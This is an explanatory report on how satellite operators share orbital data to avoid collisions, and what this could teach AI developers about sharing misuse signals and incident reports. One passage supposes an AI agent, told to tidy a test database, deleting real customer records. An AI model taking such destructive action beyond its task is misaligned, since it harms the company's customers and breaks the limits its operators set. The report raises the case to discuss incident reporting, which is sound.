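# Voluntary sharing of hazard data: satellite collision avoidance as a model for AI developers

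## How satellites avoid each other, and what AI developers could share

Satellite collision avoidance means predicting when two objects in orbit will pass dangerously close to each other and moving one of them if the risk is high enough. No single organisation has all the data needed to do this. Governments and private firms track objects from the ground, while the companies and agencies that operate satellites know where their own spacecraft are and where they plan to send them. Many of these companies compete for the same customers, but they share much of their data, mostly without being legally required to.

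AI companies also face some of the same hazards as each other. Someone who tricks one company's model into helping with a cyberattack may try the same trick on another's. A warning from the first company would help the others, but it might also reveal something about what its model can do. Sharing a satellite's trajectory reveals much less about the satellite.

### From tracking to manoeuvre

*Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia* (Tsyrulneva, 2026) reports more than 14,000 satellites in orbit and cites a European Space Agency figure of 40,000 tracked pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres. The United States military tracks these objects with a worldwide network of radars and telescopes and sends free warnings to operators. The European Union's service uses about 70 sensors and helps protect more than 700 satellites (The Brussels Times, *EU space-tracking scheme marks 10 years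 as orbital collision risks rise*, 2026). The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian system, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), to take over the military's warnings. More than 70 owners and operators had joined by August 2026, but the system was still a pilot, according to Jewett (2026) in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'*.

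Nobody watches a given satellite all the time, because there are too few sensors and most of the American ones also do military work (Silverstein, 2023, *Promoting International Cooperation to Avoid Collisions Between Satellites*). Trackers instead take scattered observations, fit an orbit to them, and use a model of gravity, air drag and the pressure of sunlight to predict where the object will go. The result is an ephemeris, a table of predicted positions and velocities. It comes with a covariance, which describes how uncertain each predicted position is in each direction. In low orbits the error is usually largest along the direction of travel, because thin air slows satellites by an amount that is hard to forecast.

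Computers then screen the predicted paths against each other by moving an imaginary box along each satellite's path and listing whatever enters it. In the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS User Handbook* (2026), the box for satellites whose lowest altitude is 500 km or less measures 0.4 km vertically, 44 km along the track and 51 km across it. TraCSS compares every catalogued object with every other twice a day, and runs four more screenings a day for working satellites. Most of the approaches it lists are harmless, because the boxes are far larger than any distance that would worry an operator.

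Any predicted entry into the box counts as a conjunction, or close approach, and triggers a conjunction data message to the operators concerned. The message gives the time of closest approach, the position and velocity of both objects at that moment, and the covariance of each. CCSDS (2024), the standards committee of the world's space agencies, maintains the format. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2014) made it an international standard, so that operators can compare warnings from services that use different methods.

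The US squadrons that send the message leave the operator to assess the risk, without instructing it to move. The operator has to calculate how likely a collision is and judge whether the data are good enough to act on. In its handbook of collision-avoidance practice, NASA (2026) advises operators to distrust a prediction if, for instance, the tracker has projected the orbit forward over a longer period than its observations cover. Even competent analysts can reach very different estimates. In April 2021, Silverstein recounts, the EU's trackers estimated a one-in-five chance that a dead weather satellite and a spent rocket body would collide, while others estimated one in fifty. Neither object could manoeuvre, and they passed each other without incident.

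The number of messages is also a problem. Buckley and Gruber, of the American research organisation MITRE, describe operators who have received millions of warnings of collisions that never happened, and worry that people learn to ignore such warnings.

If the risk stays high, the operator plans a manoeuvre. Acting early saves fuel because a smaller push is enough. But most conjunctions turn out to be harmless once new tracking data arrives, so an operator who waits can often skip the manoeuvre. NASA lets the operator choose between acting early and waiting, but asks that the manoeuvre reduce the probability of collision to roughly a thirtieth of the level that triggered action. It also asks the operator to have the new path screened before flying it, since avoiding one object can put a satellite in the way of another.

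### Why operators' own data matter

An operator usually has more precise and more recent data on its own satellite than any outside tracker. It also knows how the satellite is built, and so how strongly air and sunlight push on it. NASA gives this as a reason to prefer the operator's ephemeris to the catalogue, or at least to use both, even for a satellite that cannot manoeuvre.

The bigger gap is in predicting where satellites will go. A good enough model can predict the path of a piece of debris, but a working satellite may change course because its operator has scheduled a thruster firing. The World Economic Forum's *Space Situational Awareness Data and Information Sharing Principles* (2024) describes such manoeuvres as "nearly impossible to predict in advance" from sensor observations alone. A tracker who does not know of the plan will keep screening the path the satellite is about to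 leave and will miss any conjunction on the new one.

Avoiding a collision is harder when both satellites can move. If two operators receive the same warning and don't talk to each other, both could raise their orbits and their satellites could collide higher up. NASA considers this a danger and asks the operators to agree on which satellite will move and to keep the other on its published path until the close approach is over.

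*Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), compiled by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and signed by the large operators Amazon Leo, Eutelsat, Iridium and SpaceX, calls for ephemerides that include covariance and every planned manoeuvre. Operators should share these without restriction, starting within hours of a satellite's release from its rocket, and update them at least three times a day in low orbit. TraCSS lets an operator upload a candidate path for confidential screening, but makes the ephemeris public once the operator uploads the path as its actual plan.

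Buckley and Gruber report that some companies treat their satellites' positions as trade secrets. NASA finds this claim "simply not compelling", given the data's value for safety. The AIAA signatories say operators should disclose before launch whatever others could discover afterward. That includes a satellite's orbit, which anyone with a good radar can measure. The signatories exclude mission capabilities from the exchange as proprietary. Other operators need to know little more than whether a satellite can produce an ephemeris and whether it can maneuver to avoid a collision.

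Sharing also benefits the company that does it, because an operator that provides its ephemeris gets better warnings about its own satellite even if no one else shares. The AIAA signatories attribute their cooperation to self-interest. They have a further interest in saying so, since they argue in the same document that flexible best practices generally work better than fixed regulation. They also acknowledge that some of their practices are still aspirations. The document is therefore strong evidence of what operators believe they should do, but weaker evidence of what they all do.

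### The probability of collision

The benefit of better data can be quantified. When a satellite and another object pass each other at high speed, each moves in a nearly straight line during the encounter. Their positions at closest approach can be projected onto a plane perpendicular to their relative motion, with the satellite at the centre. They collide if the centre of the other object falls inside a disc of radius R around that point, where R is the combined radius of the two objects.

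The prediction puts the other object at a distance d from the centre, the miss distance. Its true position is uncertain, and a bell curve with standard deviation σ in each direction describes the uncertainty of both objects combined. The probability of collision, Pc, is the part of the bell curve that lies over the disc. When the disc is small compared with σ, the curve has nearly the same height all over it. So it is enough to take the height at the centre, exp(−d²/(2σ²)) / (2πσ²), and multiply by the area of the disc, πR²:

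Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) · exp(−d²/(2σ²))

*Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (Haufe, Turco and colleagues, 2026) uses Alfriend and Akella's more general version, in which the uncertainty can differ by direction. It reduces to the formula above when the uncertainty is equal in all directions. The paper treats both objects as spheres, ignores errors in velocity, and checks its results with a more exact method because the approximation becomes less accurate when the risk is high. The approximation also fails for satellites that drift slowly past each other, since their relative path curves during the encounter. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of manoeuvre design, treats those long encounters separately.

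Operators decide whether to move a satellite by comparing the probability of a collision with a manoeuvre threshold. NASA, the AIAA signatories and the European Space Agency all use 1 in 10,000. The signatories suggest considering a threshold of about 1 in 100,000 when a crash would scatter a lot of debris, and SpaceX moves its satellites at 3 in 10 million, according to *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026).

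In one example, the combined radius is 10 m, the predicted miss distance is 500 m, and the only data come from an outside tracker, with a σ of 1,000 m. The first factor of the formula is 100/2,000,000, or 5 in 100,000, and the exponential is 0.88, so Pc is about 4.4 in 100,000. That is below the usual threshold but above the stricter one, so a cautious operator would start planning a manoeuvre.

When the other operator shares its ephemeris, σ falls from 1,000 m to 100 m. If the predicted miss distance d is still 500 m, Pc falls to about 1.9 in 100 million, and the manoeuvre is unnecessary, which saves fuel. But better data can also change the predicted miss distance, because the first prediction was uncertain enough to allow a much closer pass. If the shared ephemeris puts d at 50 m, Pc is about 4.4 in 1,000, which is 44 times the usual threshold, and one of the satellites has to manoeuvre.

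| Uncertainty σ | Miss distance d | Probability of collision | At a threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 500 m | 4.4 in 100,000 | No manoeuvre |
| 100 m | 500 m | 1.9 in 100 million | No manoeuvre |
| 100 m | 50 m | 4.4 in 1,000 | Manoeuvre |

The top row is less reassuring than it looks because, with σ at 1,000 m, Pc cannot exceed 5 in 100,000 for objects of this size, even if the prediction is a direct hit. That is below the usual threshold for moving a satellite. An operator who relied on the threshold alone would never move at any uncertainty above about 707 m.

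*Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) calls this effect probability dilution. As uncertainty grows from a small value, the computed probability first rises and then falls. For a miss distance of 500 m and a radius of 10 m, the peak comes at σ of roughly 354 m, where Pc is about 1.5 in 10,000. Beyond the peak, worse data lower the computed probability without making the satellites any safer, because the bell curve spreads so wide that little of it lies over the disc. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (2025) describes the same rise and fall and warns that it makes the probability hard to interpret. A low probability from poor data is a reason to get better data, and the other operator is often the quickest source.

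### What the law requires in orbit

International law contains little on satellite collision avoidance or sharing hazard data. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continuously supervise. Article IX requires states to conduct their activities with "due regard" to the corresponding interests of other states, and to consult before doing anything that might cause harmful interference.

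UNIDIR's *Outer Space Security Lexicon*, a reference work from the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the treaty does not define due regard and that there is no settled agreement on its meaning. By analogy with the law of the sea, due regard would require a state to refrain from acts that might adversely affect others' use of the same domain. The principle is sensible, but an engineer with a conjunction two days away cannot use it to determine which satellite should move.

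No international rule settles which of two satellites on a collision course must move. At sea, a ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it, and a ship must give way to one crossing from its right. The UN space treaties contain no clear provision on right of way or evasive action between two countries' satellites, according to the International Institute of Space Law's *2026 Annual Space Law Symposium Main Points* (2026). Dickey (2023) notes that the decision is up to the individual operators. The AIAA signatories have agreed that when a satellite passes through another operator's orbit, the operator already stationed there gets the greater say in who moves, but this is a courtesy among companies and binds nobody else.

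No international rule compels an operator to share its data. The UN's guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space encourage sharing but are voluntary. A national regulator can set conditions only for the operators it licenses. Some operators cannot reach each other at all. The head of the UN's space office, Aarti Holla-Maini, told a conference that her staff had stepped in twice within a year to avert possible incidents, once between American and Chinese satellites and once between a Malaysian satellite and a North Korean one. The Strauss Center's *Strauss’ Space Traffic Conference Highlights the Need for More Coordination in Space* cites both cases as signs that the channels between some operators are unreliable.

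### Misuse signals, incidents and near misses

AI developers also know things about their own systems that competitors and other outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how people use their models.

AI developers find misuse signals, which are evidence that someone is using or trying to use a model for harm. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards. If a developer finds accounts using a jailbreak to request malicious code, the same wording may well work on a rival's model.

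An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits. For example, a company could tell an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to tidy up a test database, and the agent could delete real customer records. If an access control had blocked the deletion, the event would have been a near miss, something that could have caused harm but did not. Developers can learn from near misses without anyone being harmed, but they can also easily keep them quiet.

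How such information should travel depends on what it is for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is an attempt to sort this out. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have had a voluntary agreement to share some safety information since March 2025. In the brief, published in May 2026, it separates three activities that people often run together:

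- Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It flows in several directions, and its purpose is to learn and to prevent harm. Passing on a new jailbreak belongs here.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs one way, and usually a law or an order requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it while it is still going on. The affected developer leads it, with outside help if necessary.

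Satellite operators coordinate in two ways that aren't reports to an authority. Uploading an ephemeris, which lists a satellite's predicted positions over time, is close to information sharing. Agreeing with another operator on whose satellite will move is close to incident response.

The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that if the law made companies report every anomaly, trivial reports would make the important ones harder to find, and companies would tell each other less for fear of triggering a legal duty. The argument has force, because satellite operators already know that frequent false alarms make people pay less attention to warnings. But the Forum represents the companies that would have to file the reports, and voluntary sharing lets a company leave out whatever embarrasses it most.

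The Forum acknowledges that fear of regulatory penalties, legal liability and losing ground to competitors could stop its members from sharing. Competition is where AI differs most from satellite operations. A developer cannot check what a rival has left out of a report, whereas a satellite operator's rival can check a published path with radar. AI developers also have no agreed formula for calculating the probability of harm from a jailbreak and an estimate of uncertainty, and no threshold at which everyone acts. A developer that warns others about a jailbreak may already have fixed its own model, so much of the immediate benefit goes to its competitors.

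The AIAA signatories could leave mission capabilities out of their exchange because operators don't need to know them to avoid a collision. In AI, a model's capabilities are often the hazard, and the Forum lets its members share information about "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A useful warning may therefore show a rival what a developer has built, so it is unclear whether competing developers can keep up a voluntary exchange of warnings as satellite operators have.

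## The Space Data Association: competing operators pool their orbital data

The Space Data Association is a non-profit company on the Isle of Man through which rival satellite operators share their satellites' predicted orbits and planned manoeuvres. Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES founded it in late 2009 to turn the previous year's prototype into a permanent service. Members send their data to the association's contractor, which compares the predicted paths and warns operators whose satellites may come too close to each other.

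### From paired exchanges to a data centre

In 2008 most commercial operators looked for close approaches using two-line elements, the simplified orbits that the US military publishes. Chan, DalBello and colleagues, who worked for five large operators, told a 2009 conference that these orbits were too inaccurate for credible warnings and did not account for planned manoeuvres. An operator with a special agreement could ask the military to check a worrying approach against better data, but the process ran mostly by email and required advance notice, which operators often cannot give in an emergency.

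Some operators also exchanged data directly with their neighbours in geostationary orbit, the ring about 36,000 km up where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Each company used the format its own flight software produced, so an operator with several neighbours had to maintain several conversion tools. Twenty operators who all exchange data in pairs need 190 arrangements, compared with 20 if they exchange it through a central data centre.

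At a workshop in Washington in February 2008, operators agreed to try out such a centre. The Center for Space Standards and Innovation, an American research group, built the prototype, and by spring 2009 seven operators were regularly contributing data on more than 115 satellites. The group extended the service to low orbits in mid-2009. Kelso's *How the Space Data Center Is Improving Safety of Space Operations* reports that by early 2010 the service was screening 300 satellites for 20 operators twice a day. That was more than a quarter of all working satellites. The participants included direct competitors such as Intelsat and SES, and public bodies such as the US weather agency NOAA. The screenings took about 17 minutes on a standard desktop computer, so a lack of computing power had not held operators back.

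The founders hired a local company, ManSat, to administer the association, according to SatNews' *Inmarsat, Intelsat, SES + ManSat Bring the SDA To Fruition* (2009). The American software firm Analytical Graphics won the contract for a permanent Space Data Center, which opened on 27 July 2010 and became fully operational in April 2011.

### The collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251

The prototype still covered only geostationary satellites on 10 February 2009, when the communications satellite Iridium 33 hit Cosmos 2251, a Russian communications satellite that had probably stopped working around 1995. The collision, over Siberia, was the first known between two satellites. By June 2012 trackers had catalogued 2,201 pieces of debris from it, according to an update to CelesTrak's *Iridium 33/Cosmos 2251 Collision* (2009).

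SOCRATES, a free public service that predicted close approaches from two-line elements, had listed the approach that ended in the collision in all 14 of its reports that week. The predicted miss distance ranged from 117 m to 1.8 km. In the last report, about two hours before the collision, it was 584 m, and 151 other approaches ranked as more dangerous. Iridium's satellites had more than 1,000 predicted approaches within 5 km that week, and this one ranked 64th among them on average, so Iridium had no good reason to single it out.

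The US military had a more accurate catalogue, which it did not release. It also checked only a set list of American satellites each day, with crewed spacecraft and critical military satellites at the top. In *Billiards in space*, Weeden blames this mainly on a shortage of trained analysts. He had trained such analysts as an Air Force officer.

Even the military's catalogue lacked crucial information about Iridium 33's orbit on the day it collided with Cosmos 2251. Shepperd, an Iridium employee, reconstructs that day from company records in *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251*. At 07:10 and 08:00 UTC, Iridium 33 fired its thruster to keep its place among the company's other satellites, raising its orbit by 8.3 m. Iridium had no channel to tell the military about the firings, and the military had too little time to detect the change by tracking.

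Such a small change mattered because a satellite takes longer to complete a higher orbit. In a nearly circular orbit, it falls behind its old schedule on each lap by about 3π times the increase in height, a lag of 78 m in this case. Iridium 33 completed about five and a half laps before the collision, so it arrived about 440 m behind. Based on the positions in the military's prediction from the day before, the two satellites would have been 226 m apart if Iridium 33 had stayed on its old schedule.

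The public data were too coarse to show any of this, even after the collision. Weeden checked the published orbits soon afterwards and found no appreciable change in either satellite's position.

In 2011 the military and Iridium replayed the event with archived data. The table shows the collision probabilities that different combinations of data would have given on 9 February, the day Iridium planned the manoeuvre. Five of the six calculation methods Shepperd tried give roughly these figures.

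| Data for Iridium 33, combined with the military's orbit for Cosmos 2251 | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| Military's orbit, no manoeuvre | Less than 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| Military's orbit, planned manoeuvre added | 1 in 100 million |
| Iridium's own orbit and manoeuvre plan | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with a more cautious covariance | 1 in 30 |

Iridium's own data would have raised the collision probability well above the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the company would have rejected the manoeuvre. Telling the military about the manoeuvre would not have been enough. The probability in the second row stays low probably because the military understated its uncertainty about Iridium 33's height, although Shepperd notes that the assumed size of Cosmos 2251 could also be wrong. He was working with hindsight, but says the risk could have been found with techniques that existed in 2009.

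The collision is a better argument for sharing data with a tracker than with competitors. Cosmos 2251 was dead, so it had no operator to upload an ephemeris. A pool of commercial operators would have had only its public orbit, with an error of 1 to 2 km even before it was projected forward. Iridium had already found that combining its own precise data with such orbits would have required too many manoeuvres. Its main remedy after the collision was an arrangement with the military. Since 2009 it has sent the military every planned manoeuvre and in return received data on objects that come close to its satellites.

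Pooling among competitors helps most when both satellites can manoeuvre.

### What happens to a member's data

A member uploads the predicted path of each satellite, including planned manoeuvres, along with contact details for the people who control it. The centre converts the data into a common format because operators use different coordinate systems and ways of counting time, and confusing them can ruin a prediction. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7.5 km a second, so an error of one second puts its predicted position off by about 7.5 km. Chan and colleagues found that central conversion encouraged companies to take part because it relieved them of the work.

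The association also checks the data independently when a member joins and once a year after that, according to a presentation by Chan, who later became its chairman. The checks confirm that the conversion works and can reveal faults in a member's sensors or processing.

Members' data do not cover debris or other companies' satellites. For these, the Space Data Center used the US catalogue, with both two-line elements and more precise orbits, according to the Space Data Association's *Space Data Center*. Tomkins (2014) reported in *Association of satellite operators joins program for space safety* that the association signed a data-sharing agreement with the US military in August 2014, formalizing years of informal cooperation.

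The centre then screens the paths against each other. In the prototype, operators chose their own conditions for a warning, such as any object coming within 25 km of their satellites. The system that replaced the Space Data Center in January 2026 generates an artificial covariance for members' ephemerides to calculate a probability of collision, according to the Space Data Association's *Space Safety Portal*. It can also calculate a maximum probability, usually the highest that any level of uncertainty would produce, which guards against probability dilution.

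Members of the prototype could open the full analysis of a conjunction online, including the orbital data behind it, and rerun the calculation. The centre could not pass an operator's data to anyone else without that operator's approval. In a 2026 information sheet, the Space Data Association promises that an alert will disclose "only the minimum necessary data". This limit protects the member whose satellite is involved, but leaves the other operator with less to check. Each operator can find whom to call in the contact list.

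The association's leaders are not independent of its members. David Zamora, who became chairman in January 2026, is head of flight dynamics at Eutelsat (Space Data Association, 2026). Competitors therefore have to rely on the outside contractor, technical barriers and the contract they have all signed to protect their data.

### What the contract allows

Operators had several reasons to hesitate before sharing data, according to the Space Data Association's *Data Sharing* (2024). A competitor might misuse the data or pass them on. Disclosure might also expose an operator's negligence and put its licence at risk, and the association suggests this fear could make companies reluctant to share even their contact details.

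Every member signs an agreement with the association under Isle of Man law, which permits only the uses of data that it lists. Members may always use the data for flight safety, but they may not retransmit them or build other products from them without the owner's consent. They must also supply accurate and timely data, including satellite locations, contact details and planned manoeuvres. This amounts to a reciprocity condition, under which only those who contribute data receive the data of others.

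A member that deliberately breaks the agreement faces unlimited financial liability. Cacioni (2024), in *Non-Governmental Entity Support for Public/Private Sector Data Sharing*, explains that each contract is between the association and one member, but members also have rights under each other's contracts. An operator can therefore sue a competitor for misusing its data.

As of May 2024, nobody had alleged any misuse. The threat of unlimited liability may have deterred it, or the data may not be very tempting, since trackers can measure most of them anyway. The contract does little to ease fear of regulators, because an agreement between companies does not stop a government from investigating one of them.

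An intermediary for AI developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, could adopt most of these terms, but they would protect its members less. A court can enforce the rule against passing on a rival's ephemeris. But a developer that learns from a warning what a rival's model can do may change its research plans without passing anything on, and the rival would struggle to prove that it had.

### Who joined and who stayed out

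Membership soon spread beyond the founders' part of the industry. In August 2012, NASA signed an agreement to use the service, according to SatNews' *Space Data Association + NASA… Driven By The Details (Business)* (2012). The German Aerospace Center joined in 2015 (Space Data Association, 2015). SatNews (2017) reported that the satellite operators Omnispace and Spire had joined, along with ExoAnalytic Solutions, which tracks satellites with telescopes. The newest member in mid-2026 was Space42, an Emirati company, according to the Space Data Association's *Coordinating an efficient space environment* (2026).

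In a letter to the US Department of Commerce, the Space Data Association (2023) counted 31 operators with 763 spacecraft, including more than half of all active satellites in geostationary orbit. That is more than twice as many spacecraft as in 2010. But the prototype covered over a quarter of all working satellites, while 763 would be about 5% of the more than 14,000 now in orbit.

Starlink accounts for most of the difference. SpaceX operates more than 11,000 of these satellites, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026), and the association's count of 479 spacecraft in low and medium orbits is far too small to include them. Kelso's list of the 20 early participants contains no Russian or Chinese operator. Shepperd warns that Iridium still has conjunctions with a few operators whose countries put up barriers to cooperation, and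 thinks one of these could cause the next major collision. In 2009, Chan and colleagues mentioned companies that lacked the resources to monitor close approaches at all.

Cacioni, then the association's executive director, asked UN member states in April 2024 to require operators to share data for space safety. In 2023, the association had told the US government that persuasion was better than coercion, but that binding rules would probably come as orbits filled up. Its request to the UN suggests that it no longer expected persuasion alone to bring in the remaining operators.

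Members share the costs of the association, but they can get warnings elsewhere for free. The EU's tracking service is open to operators inside and outside the EU, and more than 400 organisations use it, according to The Brussels Times. The US government is piloting a service called TraCSS, and SpaceX expanded its own free service, Stargaze, in August 2026 (SatNews, *SpaceX Expands 'Stargaze' Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*, 2026).

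In its 2023 letter, the association said it could eventually close the Space Data Center if TraCSS or another good service became available. It expected to continue as a forum for exchanging information and agreeing on good practice. Two years later, after considering several bids, it instead hired the technology company GMV to build a new system, according to the Space Data Association's *SDA Selects GMV to Deliver Next Generation Safety of Spaceflight System* (2025). GMV also works on the EU and US services.

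### Evidence that pooling prevents collisions

The association's 2023 letter includes figures for its membership and the availability of its computers (more than 99.99%), but no count of collisions avoided. Such a count would be hard to produce, because most manoeuvres are made to avoid collisions that would not have happened anyway. Weeden cites the French space agency, which screened 15 satellites in low orbit in 2008 and moved them twice, each time for a collision probability above 1 in 100. At a probability of 1 in 100, an operator would have to manoeuvre a hundred times, on average, to prevent one collision.

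A clean safety record would not show whether data sharing prevents collisions either. Weeden knew of only eight accidental collisions in orbit by early 2009, despite hundreds to thousands of close approaches every day. A few hundred satellites could easily go 15 years without a collision whether or not their operators shared data.

There is better evidence that pooling improves predictions. Kelso reports that operators usually know their own satellites' positions about ten times more accurately than outside trackers do. An error ten times smaller in each of three dimensions makes the volume where the satellite might be 1,000 times smaller, which greatly reduces false alarms. Chan and colleagues had already found that most of the threats they identified in the public data were less serious once operators exchanged information or used more precise orbits.

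The association also helped run an exercise in September 2020 that combined operators' data with government and commercial tracking. By the association's own account, positions in geostationary orbit became ten times more accurate, while those in low orbit improved by 10% to 50%. The exercise does not show how much of the gain came from operators' data and how much from the extra tracking.

The members' behaviour also suggests that the service is useful to them. They have kept it going since 2010 without government money, and chose to replace its ageing system even though free alternatives existed. But the association also once investigated building its own catalogue of objects in the higher orbits from commercial tracking data, which would have made it less dependent on the US military. It concluded that the technology existed but too few members were willing to fund it.

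## Close approaches with and without contact: Aeolus in 2019, Tiangong in 2021

Members of the Space Data Association can look up whom to call when two of their satellites are about to pass too close. Operators outside such a group have to find each other first. In 2019 the European Space Agency (ESA) was in touch with SpaceX about a close approach, lost contact as the risk rose, and moved its own satellite, Aeolus. In 2021 China twice moved its crewed space station, Tiangong, to avoid SpaceX satellites, and neither side's account includes any contact between the operators beforehand.

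### Aeolus and Starlink 44

Aeolus was an ESA satellite that measured Earth's winds from a low orbit. In late August 2019, American tracking data pointed to a close approach on 2 September with Starlink 44, one of the first 60 satellites in SpaceX's internet network. Starlink satellites normally work at about 550 km, but The Space Review reported that SpaceX was lowering this one to test its propulsion and had brought it down to around 310 km.

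According to ESA (2019), its analysts contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and within a day the company replied that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening the probability of collision passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's manoeuvre threshold, for the first time. By Sunday the probability had risen to about 1 in 1,000, and ESA commanded Aeolus to climb 350 m. The thrusters fired on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter.

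SpaceX explained its silence in a statement that appears in SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*. When the two teams last exchanged emails, on 28 August, the probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and both thought a manoeuvre unnecessary. Later American updates raised it to 1.69 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the operator on call from seeing the messages about the increase. The company said that if the operator had seen them, it would have worked out with ESA which satellite should move.

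The bug was not the only cause. According to SpaceNews, David Goldstein, a SpaceX director, told a conference later that month that the approach had fallen on a three-day holiday weekend and that Starlink 44's automatic collision avoidance was inactive during the test. By then, other Starlink satellites had made 21 avoidance manoeuvres on their own, all around objects that could not manoeuvre. Goldstein expected that operators would still have to talk to each other when both satellites could manoeuvre.

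ESA said the early contact had helped because it knew that Starlink 44 would stay on its predicted path. But SpaceX had given that answer when the risk was low, and had not promised to stick to it. With automatic avoidance switched on, the software could have moved the satellite on Monday regardless of what an employee had written the previous Wednesday. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said nobody was at fault. He said that without traffic rules, avoiding a collision "depends entirely on the pragmatism of the operators involved".

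### The agreement between NASA and SpaceX

NASA and SpaceX removed this uncertainty for their own spacecraft by agreeing in advance who moves. They signed a *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* in January 2021, which NASA announced that March. Under the agreement, Starlink satellites manoeuvre and NASA's spacecraft keep to their planned paths, so that they don't both move and collide.

The agreement also covers the data that make this possible. SpaceX sends Starlink's ephemerides to the US military and NASA at least three times a day, and reports any satellite that can no longer manoeuvre. NASA tells SpaceX about late manoeuvres that the military has not yet screened, and gives at least eight hours' notice of an emergency change. Each side names the people the other should contact. They also agree to arrange a backup for Space-Track, the US military's website for exchanging these data.

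A missed email matters less under such a rule, because NASA can stay on course without waiting for a reply. The rule fails if SpaceX has lost control of a Starlink satellite and doesn't say so in time. The agreement allows for such cases, in which NASA would have to move instead.

The agreement's legal commitments are fairly weak. NASA and SpaceX each promise only "reasonable efforts", neither pays the other, and either can leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement lasts ten years at most and creates no new legal claims. NASA told SpaceNews that it grew out of their work together on human and cargo spaceflight, not out of any particular incident. They already had good reasons to trust each other, and NASA was one of SpaceX's customers.

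AI developers could copy this part of the arrangement more easily than the exchange of data, because it doesn't require a company to reveal what its models can do. They could name a contact for urgent warnings, set a deadline for replying, and decide who acts first when the same attack threatens several models.

The agreement protects only NASA's spacecraft. In April 2021, a month after NASA announced it, China launched Tianhe, the core module of Tiangong.

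### The passes of 1 July and 21 October 2021

Tiangong was flying at about 390 km, well below the working Starlink satellites. The two Starlink satellites it avoided were not at their working altitude. Starlink-1095 had spent over a year at about 555 km before coming down to about 382 km between 16 May and 24 June 2021. Starlink-2305 was still climbing when it passed through the station's altitude in October.

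The best independent reconstruction is by Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks spaceflight from public orbital data. The Space Review's *The Starlink-China Space Station near-collision* (2022) reprints his findings, which the table summarises.

| | 1 July 2021 | 21 October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Starlink-1095 | Starlink-2305 |
| Station's manoeuvre | About 09:50 UTC | About 03:16 UTC |
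| Predicted closest approach | About 13:15 UTC | About 22:00 UTC |
| Distance if the station had not moved | About 1 km or less | Less than 1 km |
| Avoidance by the Starlink satellite | Apparently a small manoeuvre | None apparent |

Three astronauts were aboard each time, and the October crew had arrived less than a week earlier. Wall (2021), in *China's Tianhe space station module dodged SpaceX Starlink satellites twice this year*, reports that the Starlink satellite passed about 3 km from the station in October, after the station had moved. Bloomberg News (2021) reports that the distance might have been a few hundred metres if the station had not moved.

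These distances are rough because McDowell worked from the public two-line elements, which are especially unreliable for satellites under continuous thrust. Reports also differ on which way Starlink-2305 was moving. SpaceNews (2021) initially reported that both satellites were apparently descending at the end of their lives, but McDowell's later analysis indicates that Starlink-2305 was climbing.

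His most worrying finding is that, if Starlink-1095 did make an avoidance manoeuvre in July, two spacecraft were dodging each other at around the same time, apparently without either operator telling the other. The NASA agreement was meant to prevent this situation. Nothing went wrong, but neither operator could have known in advance that the two manoeuvres would be safe in combination.

McDowell could confirm without help from either operator that the passes happened and that the station moved. In a dispute between two AI developers, most of the evidence would be in private logs.

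### What China and the United States told the UN

China raised the matter with the UN in a diplomatic note dated 3 December 2021, five months after the July pass. Pekingnology's *China Space Station conducted evasive manoeuvres to avoid collisions* (2021) reproduces the English text. China cited its treaty duty to report dangers facing astronauts, and asked the UN to remind states that they are responsible for what their private companies do in space.

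According to China's note, Starlink-1095 had stayed in its lower orbit for a week before the pass, and China says only that the station moved "for safety reasons". Starlink-2305, by contrast, was manoeuvring continuously, so "the manoeuvre strategy was unknown and orbital errors were hard to be assessed". China gives no miss distance or probability of collision for either pass and mentions no attempt to contact SpaceX or the US government.

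The United States replied on 28 January 2022 in a note published by the United Nations, *Note verbale datée du 28 janvier 2022* (2022). It said that US Space Command had not found a significant probability of collision in either pass, so neither had met the threshold for an emergency warning. The United States said that if the probability had been significant, it would have written directly to China's designated contact, and that it had been sending China such warnings since November 2014. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact Space Command, SpaceX or any other American body about the passes before China's note to the UN.

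Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, rejected this on 10 February. According to Global Times' *US denial of SpaceX satellites’ close encounters endangering China’s crewed space station* (2022), he said that China had emailed the American side several times after the incidents and got no answer. He said the satellites had been manoeuvring continuously with unknown intentions, and that the astronauts had faced a real and urgent threat. He also said the United States had no right to set the emergency threshold alone. His description goes further than China's own note, which complains of continuous manoeuvring only in the October incident.

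The State Department then repeated that it had no record of any such contact, according to Breaking Defense's *US awaits answers after China cries foul over purported sat threat* (2022). The department had asked China for its collision estimates and contact details for the team that flies the station. As of 23 February, Space Command was still waiting for a direct response.

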